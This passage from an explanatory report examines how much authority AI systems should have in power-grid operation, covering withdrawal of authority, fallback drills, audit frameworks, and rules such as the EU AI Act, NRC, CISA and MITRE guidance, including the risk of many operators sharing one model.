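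It is difficult to choose which signs should send a decision to a person. *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of the field, includes awareness of uncertainty and detection of unfamiliar inputs in its first layer of protection. But a model can be confident and wrong, especially in conditions that are new to it. It is useful to add signs that don't depend on the model's own confidence estimate, such as two sensors that disagree, measurements that stop updating, or a proposal far from what a simple rule would recommend.

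False alarms will be common even with a good detector. Suppose conditions are dangerous for the AI in one hour out of 1,000, and the detector flags 90% of those hours but also 1% of normal ones. Over 10,000 hours, it catches nine dangerous hours, misses one, and withdraws the AI's authority unnecessarily about 100 times. The crew would have to take over roughly every four days, which would be a nuisance but would also keep them in practice.

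Withdrawing authority from AI systems can itself spread problems. If 20 operators use the same detector to trigger withdrawal, a region-wide storm could end the authority of all 20 systems within a minute, much as protection devices disconnected Spanish power plants one after another. Operators could reduce this risk by withdrawing authority in stages, starting with the largest actions. They could also hand control to simpler software rather than to people, who have the least attention to spare during a storm. Conklin and colleagues propose that the AI handle more minor alerts as operators get busier, which is compatible with withdrawing authority if the AI gains small tasks while losing large ones.

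Manual fallback needs regular drills. Antukh (2026), in *When AI Meets the Power Grid*, advises company boards that they must test it rigorously, and Sharma and Pursiainen call for heavy investment in exercises and simulator training. In a drill, the operator switches off the AI, preferably in a simulator and without warning the crew, and times how long the crew takes to understand the state of the network and bring it under control. The result should influence which decisions the AI is allowed to make. If a crew needs 15 minutes to diagnose a problem that damages a line in 12 minutes, the operator has to reduce the AI's authority over that line or improve the training.

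Drills give limited statistical assurance. Five crews that each practise four times a year complete 20 drills a year. If all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Drills are better at uncovering specific problems, such as a display that goes blank when the AI stops.

Someone also has to check that the limits, fallbacks and drills exist. In an April 2026 preprint, Rana, an independent researcher, set out a framework for the American bulk power system called the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E). It has 111 controls, each a requirement for an auditor to check, grouped into 11 areas of risk. The controls cover AI used to forecast load, coordinate small generators and batteries, assess possible failures and advise operators. They span seven stages of a system's life: govern, design, implement, assure, monitor, respond and recover.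 Rana links the controls to existing cybersecurity and AI standards and wants utilities to use them alongside their current compliance work. Rana followed the preprint in May with an analysis of where the American grid's cybersecurity standards do not cover AI.

A framework like this can help a utility prove that it has the safeguards it claims, which the other methods mostly assume. But meeting a long list of controls doesn't determine how much authority AI should have. *Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure* (2026) maps a set of controls to several of the same standards, and in its example a transmission operator's defences defeat an attack without human intervention. Another utility could meet the same standards with a person approving every step.

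EPRI wants its SAFERai.power initiative to spare each electricity company from inventing its own assessment. The initiative provides a risk framework and tools for evaluating AI before deployment. It is meant to help the electricity sector apply existing standards and the EU's AI Act, not to replace them.

### Four functions on one grid

The table compares two methods on the regional grid from the earlier example, which has 40 transformers and 60 breakers. The first sorts decisions using Sharma and Pursiainen's assignments, and the second grants authority that lapses. The limits in the table are invented.

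| Function | Sorting | Limits on the AI | If authority lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a short circuit | Machine alone | May suggest new relay settings but not apply them | Relays keep their approved settings |
| Adjusting voltage | Machine acts, person supervises | One step at a time; at most five transformers a minute in the same direction | Transformers hold their position |
| Restoring lines after a blackout | Person approves | May reconnect blocks of up to 15 MW while frequency is steady | Person approves every reconnection |
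| Choosing which districts lose power | People command | May choose only from a list that people have approved | Fixed rotation |

Both methods leave fault clearing to a machine. Sorting gives less guidance on who may change the relay's settings, a slower decision with wider effects. Under the limits in the table, a conventional relay clears the fault, and an engineer reviews any setting the AI suggests.

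Even in a routine job such as adjusting voltage, a person supervising 40 transformers may not notice in time that all of them are moving the same way. The five-a-minute limit slows this down even if nobody notices. Deciding what the transformers should do when authority lapses is harder. Holding them all still is sensible in a power shortage, when further steps could lower the network's voltage, but it would be a poor response to the rising voltage that Spain faced in 2025, when operators needed to connect equipment within seconds. No single fallback action is safe in both cases, so the operator needs a simpler controller that still responds to voltage.

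The methods differ most on restoring power after a blackout. If people approve all 30 reconnections at two minutes each, the blackout lasts an hour longer. If 18 of the reconnections are blocks of 15 MW or less, the limits in the table let the AI reconnect those without approval, and approving the other 12 adds only 24 minutes. But the 18 small blocks could total 270 MW, enough to overload a weak grid even though each block is within its limit. The operator would also have to cap the total that the AI can reconnect before a person checks.

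A rule that ends the AI's authority in unfamiliar conditions is hard to apply after a blackout, when much of the network is dead and many measurements are missing, so nearly everything looks unfamiliar. A strict detector would end the AI's authority before the first reconnection, which would amount to requiring human approval for everything. A looser one would let the AI act in conditions it has met only in simulation. The T&D World practitioner's preference for scenarios approved in advance is a reasonable compromise, provided the actual blackout resembles one of them.

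Choosing which districts lose power raises a question of fairness, and Sharma and Pursiainen give decisions with ethical trade-offs to people. But a person can't choose districts in the few seconds before a grid collapses. People can make most of the choice months earlier by exempting hospitals, setting a maximum time without power and deciding how to rotate outages among districts. A machine can then apply those rules.

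The instructions matter because an efficient system may keep cutting power to the same people. Suppose a power line is overloaded by 40 MW. Cutting 10 MW of demand in district A reduces the overload by 8 MW, while cutting 10 MW in district B reduces it by 5 MW. An AI that minimises lost supply will always cut 50 MW in A rather than 80 MW in B. Residents of A might reasonably ask that the districts take turns, although this means cutting an extra 30 MW whenever it is B's turn. A simulator can calculate the extra 30 MW, but people who answer to both districts should decide whether fairness is worth it.

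*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a standard that defines who may override an automated system, what evidence they need and which safe state the system falls back to. It also proposes audits in which citizens take part. Its simulated cases include load shedding on a smart grid. When power has to be cut within seconds, such an override would be most useful before the emergency, when people can still change the list of districts to cut, and afterwards, when they can change which district is next.

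### Does a fixed line become obsolete?

A limit that suited the AI of 2024 may be too strict for the AI of 2026. If a system chooses reconnections better than the person who approves them, waiting for approval leaves customers without power for longer, and they may get a worse decision. Threats can also become too fast for human approval. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that current rules assume people are central to decisions, and that this assumption fails when a smart grid must be defended at machine speed.

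An operator can answer much of this objection by letting the line between human and AI decisions move, but only under fixed conditions. The 15 MW limit on reconnections could rise to 30 MW once the system has handled a set number of simulated blackouts with no increase in tail losses and the crews have passed their drills without the system. Each new version of the model would have to meet the same conditions, because the earlier tests didn't cover it.

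*When Not to Automate* includes a timetable for reviewing automated jobs quarterly and those that stay with people yearly. It also projects that resilience risk will fall by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable, so the job of sorting out computer failures, now at 0.82, would take about six years to reach the cut-off of 0.70. The risk of losing unwritten knowledge is projected to rise by 0.03 a year because staff see fewer routine cases. A job that scores 0.62 on knowledge passes today but would fail in three years, at 0.71. These rates are expert estimates, and the researchers have not yet built the projections into their software.

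The second projection shows a weakness in relying on reviews. By the time the job fails, it may have been automated for three years, and the people who could take it back may have left. Reviews can also keep expanding the AI's authority, because each quiet year looks like a reason to grant more, although 20 years without a widespread failure would be only weak evidence about rare ones. An operator therefore has to decide in advance what would make it reduce the AI's authority, such as a failed drill or a run of emergencies unlike those in the simulator.

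Some reasons for keeping a decision with people also remain as strong when AI improves. A more accurate system would give the residents of districts A and B a better estimate of what is lost by taking turns, but it still would not be answerable to them for the choice.

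## What laws and sector rules require

As of late 2026, none of the main rules on AI in infrastructure sets a general maximum for how much autonomy a system may have, so some of these choices remain with operators. European law requires oversight that suits a system's autonomy, nuclear regulators rank levels of autonomy but don't cap them, and the strictest guidance on industrial control is voluntary. Some of the firmest limits come from older staffing rules that don't mention AI.

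### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include some that protect infrastructure. The requirement closest to a limit on autonomy is in Article 14, on human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

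A more autonomous system may therefore need more oversight, but Article 14 doesn't forbid any level of autonomy for infrastructure. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. EU legislators wrote no similar rule for reconnecting a city after a blackout.

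The stop button lets people override the system, but Article 14 does not explicitly require a fallback. The words "safe state" might partly fill that gap, though a grid may have no single state in which it is safe to halt. The article also sets no test for whether people have time to intervene. However, it does require that they can oversee the system "effectively", and a court might decide that a supervisor who always acts too late does not meet that requirement.

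### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and few infrastructure systems may qualify. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists three conditions for the critical infrastructure category, taken from the Commission's draft guidance. The system must be a "safety component", meaning it directly protects infrastructure from risks that would lead to physical harm or property damage. Its intended use must concern digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive.

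The guidance was still a draft in September 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge.

The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how narrow the high-risk category is. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that analyses traffic without changing anything is not. A system that forecasts energy demand is not high-risk either, because other systems handle the core safety functions.

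In one example, an AI system supervised by a person forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on a grid. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies that trade electricity, affect the stability of the grid and interrupt supply. It would still not class the system as high-risk, because there is no "direct link" between the system and the harm. But cascades often spread through indirect links, as when one operator's error changes what the others do, so a test that counts only direct harm leaves out much of what makes a risk systemic.

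Other examples are hard to tell apart. A system that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it is meant to support decisions about load distribution or stability, but not if it is meant to find anomalies for an operator to check, because then it only adds to the information behind a decision. A utility buying an anomaly detector might reasonably think both descriptions fit.

Autonomy's role in this classification is unclear. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft says human involvement can't remove a system from the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Yet the Commission excludes a system that warns of outages partly because it does not act by itself. Giving that system authority to switch loads might therefore make it high-risk, even though autonomy is not formally a criterion.

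The AI that reconnects lines in the earlier example is harder to classify. Its main purpose is to restore supply, so a utility could argue that it runs the grid rather than protects it. The Commission describes one high-risk system, which detects heavy objects on weak bridges, as an addition not needed to manage the bridge, "comparable to an emergency button". On that reasoning, an extra alarm could count as a safety component while the AI that operates the network might not. The traffic-light example supports the opposite conclusion, since that system controls traffic.

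### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies to infrastructure yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

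Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Standards could give inspectors a way to test whether oversight is "commensurate", for instance by requiring simulator trials of how long crews take to respond. Until such standards exist, providers have to decide for themselves how much oversight a given level of autonomy needs.

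Systems already in use may be exempt from the duties for much longer. McCann FitzGerald explains that the Act will not cover a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private utility installs a high-risk system before that 2027 date to give advice only, and three years later lets it act on that advice, the software may be almost the same. Whether Article 14 applies could then depend on whether the new permissions count as a significant change in design.

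### Nuclear plants and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own scale of AI autonomy. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) describes the draft strategic plan, in which the scale runs from level 1, where people make the decisions, to level 4, where machines make them with full autonomy, and regulation would vary with the level. The final version, the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027, calls the levels notional. They help the agency prepare for applications and do not limit what a plant may do.

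In September 2024, the NRC published a paper on AI principles with the Canadian and British nuclear regulators. One of the paper's themes, according to GlobalSpec's *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector*, is how to manage a system based on both its autonomy and the consequences if it fails. A regulator who used both measures could treat adjusting voltage and reconnecting lines differently, which was not possible with the autonomy scales alone in the earlier example.

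The NRC has also looked for where its existing guidance would not fit AI. One gap that Nuclear Engineering International describes concerns control rooms, where current guides explain how to keep the air breathable and radiation low for the people inside. If AI allowed a plant to run fully autonomously, the guidance might instead focus on protecting equipment. In the analysis, an empty control room is a reason to revise the guides rather than something the regulator must forbid.

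Other nuclear rules do restrict autonomy indirectly. US regulations have long required a licensed operator at the controls of a running power reactor. This guarantees that a person is present, but not that they understand what an AI system is doing.

By late 2026, the NRC had not set limits based on its autonomy scale. Its *Super Intelligence* page lists a public workshop in September 2026 on regulatory and technical questions, but no new rule on autonomy. The page's name comes from a presidential order that month, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A separate NRC plan, published in September 2025, covers the agency's own use of AI.

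Aviation has what amounts to a temporary limit on AI autonomy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into assistance to people (level 1), teamwork between people and AI (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only the first two levels, so a manufacturer can't use it to show that a level 3 system is safe. This holds back autonomy without a formal ban, and EASA could remove the obstacle by extending the guidance. In November 2025, it began consulting on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

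### Guidance for control rooms and power grids

Nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, give the most direct advice against autonomy. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure unless a human is in the loop, and says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

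The warning about language models applies to one kind of technology making one kind of decision, at any level of autonomy. The advice on active control concerns autonomy, but the word "limit" leaves room for exceptions, and the guidance sets no maximum. CISA is cautious because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, a reason similar to the response-time inequality in the earlier discussion of supervisors.

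CISA also covers fallback, which Article 14 does not explicitly require. It says operators should decide for themselves, in advance, what level of performance is poor enough to stop using the AI, and should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. In a worked example on generator maintenance, CISA gives figures for network traffic (no more than 80% of capacity) and the hoped-for cut in downtime (25%), but none for how much the AI may decide.

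The document is voluntary, so operators may ignore all of it. It covers software agents as well as simpler machine learning, so a vendor cannot take its product out of its scope by calling it an agent.

NERC, the reliability body for the North American grid, has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it too is guidance. NERC's binding standards require certified operators in the control-room positions that run the grid. Like the nuclear staffing rule, these standards do not by themselves require human approval before an AI system acts, so a utility with a fully staffed control room could still let software reconnect every line.

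### Limits on consequences and limits on models

A regulator could avoid defining autonomy by setting a limit on the damage a function could cause. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), from MITRE, an American non-profit that advises the government, proposes that the government first define what losses of life, money or essential services would be unacceptable. The government would then identify which sectors depend on AI, which of their functions use it, and which of those functions could exceed the limit if someone disrupted them. Decisions about whether to use AI for a function and how strongly to protect it would come after that.

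MITRE admits that any numerical limit will be partly arbitrary and suggests reusing values the government already applies to critical infrastructure. This would be consistent, but the US government does not publish some of those values, so outsiders could not check whether a utility complied. MITRE also thinks rough scenarios are enough, because they only need to show whether the harm is of the right order of magnitude. The proposal covers cyberattacks, but the same limit could apply to an AI system that failed without being attacked.

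The second approach is to set limits on the model itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises the companies that develop the most capable models and the governments that might regulate them. It recommends generous safety margins because estimates of rare disasters are so uncertain, and it judges how much risk a model adds by comparison with an appropriate base case. Its risk categories include help with weapons or cyberattacks, deception, and autonomy, meaning that people lose oversight of the model.

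The recommendations include cascading and simultaneous model failures in their definition of intolerable risk, but they focus on the developer rather than on the systems that others build with a model. They note that capability often serves as an imperfect proxy for risk. For infrastructure it can be a very poor one, because a test of the model alone would give the same result whether the model advised on voltage or reconnected a region after a blackout.

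The MITRE proposal better fits the idea of a turning point, beyond which more autonomy raises risk, because it starts with a function and its place in society. But its test is whether the worst outcome is acceptable, rather than whether the next increase in autonomy raises risk. More autonomy can therefore make a function riskier while its consequences are still below MITRE's limit, and a function above the limit may be safer with AI than without it.

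### One system at a time

| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Limit on autonomy | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet in effect for infrastructure | None for infrastructure | One system, or linked systems with a joint purpose |
| NRC levels | Planning aid | None | One nuclear application |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary guidance | Limited control without a human in the loop | One operator's systems and suppliers |
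| MITRE | Proposal | Depends on the consequences | A function, with attention to widely used models |
| Raman and colleagues | Proposal | A limit on models, not on their use | A model |

None of these rules limits the share of operators that can use the same model. The EU's draft guidance treats several linked AI systems as one if they serve a joint high-risk purpose, which prevents a company from splitting an agent into parts that each look harmless. But 20 utilities that separately buy the same model have not built a joint system, so each would assess its own copy.

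The condition about critical entities could widen the gap. Suppose 20 small water companies use the same AI safety component, and none is important enough to be designated a critical entity. Each company's system would then fall outside the infrastructure category, even though one bad update could disrupt all 20 at once.

Another part of the AI Act does consider how widely a model has spread. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk based partly on its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The resulting duties fall on the model's developer. A specialised grid controller would probably not count as a general-purpose model. A country might also have only a few dozen grid operators, so even if all of them adopted the same model, the number of users would be far below 10,000.

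CISA warns that AI may increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly, but its remedies are for individual operators. It tells them to keep an inventory of AI components and to ask suppliers where their models come from and where they run. If regulators collected those answers, they could see how many operators depend on the same model. MITRE addresses this shared dependence most directly, describing a hypothetical flaw in a model that dozens of industries use. It suggests classifying the models used in critical infrastructure and paying special attention to the common ones, but it sets no limit on how many operators may share one.

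A limit on consequences can also miss the risk from shared models if regulators apply it to each operator separately. Suppose a regional grid can survive a sudden loss of up to 600 MW, and each of 20 operators has an AI system that could wrongly disconnect 50 MW. Each system is well within the limit, but if all 20 run the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the region loses 1,000 MW.

### The case for flexible duties and the case for fixed limits

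Flexible duties such as Article 14 allow for the differences between functions. A rule that a person must approve every action with serious consequences would ban protective relays and automatic load shedding, which would probably make blackouts more frequent. If a rule depended on a system's level on an autonomy scale, two regulators could give the same system different levels. MITRE argues that measures aimed at the cause of a risk make better use of limited resources than wholesale requirements. A fixed limit might also keep people in charge of a task after AI had learned to do it more safely.

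The first argument for fixed limits is that a flexible duty lets the provider or operator decide what oversight is "commensurate", even though it gains from autonomy and bears only part of the harm from a regional failure. Its record will rarely show that it judged wrongly, since even a dangerous system can go many years without a large failure. An inspector who disagrees therefore has little evidence, whereas a breach of a fixed limit shows up in a log.

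Experience with cybersecurity supports binding rules, though it does not support any particular limit. MITRE reports that after a decade of voluntary adoption, US infrastructure sectors still had no common minimum of security practices. The sectors that made the most progress, such as electricity, tended to have a history of security regulation. CISA's advice on AI also relies on voluntary adoption.

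The two approaches are compatible if rules fix the outcome and let the level of autonomy vary. The N-1 rule already does this by letting operators decide how to meet it. A similar rule for AI might require the grid to survive a wrong action by any one system, and the simultaneous failure of every system that runs the same model. In the example with 20 operators, it would allow at most 12 to share a model, since 12 times 50 MW is 600 MW. The other eight would need a different model or smaller permissions.

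Even this limit might be too loose, because different models can make the same mistakes. Regulators would also have to know which model each operator runs and what it is allowed to do.
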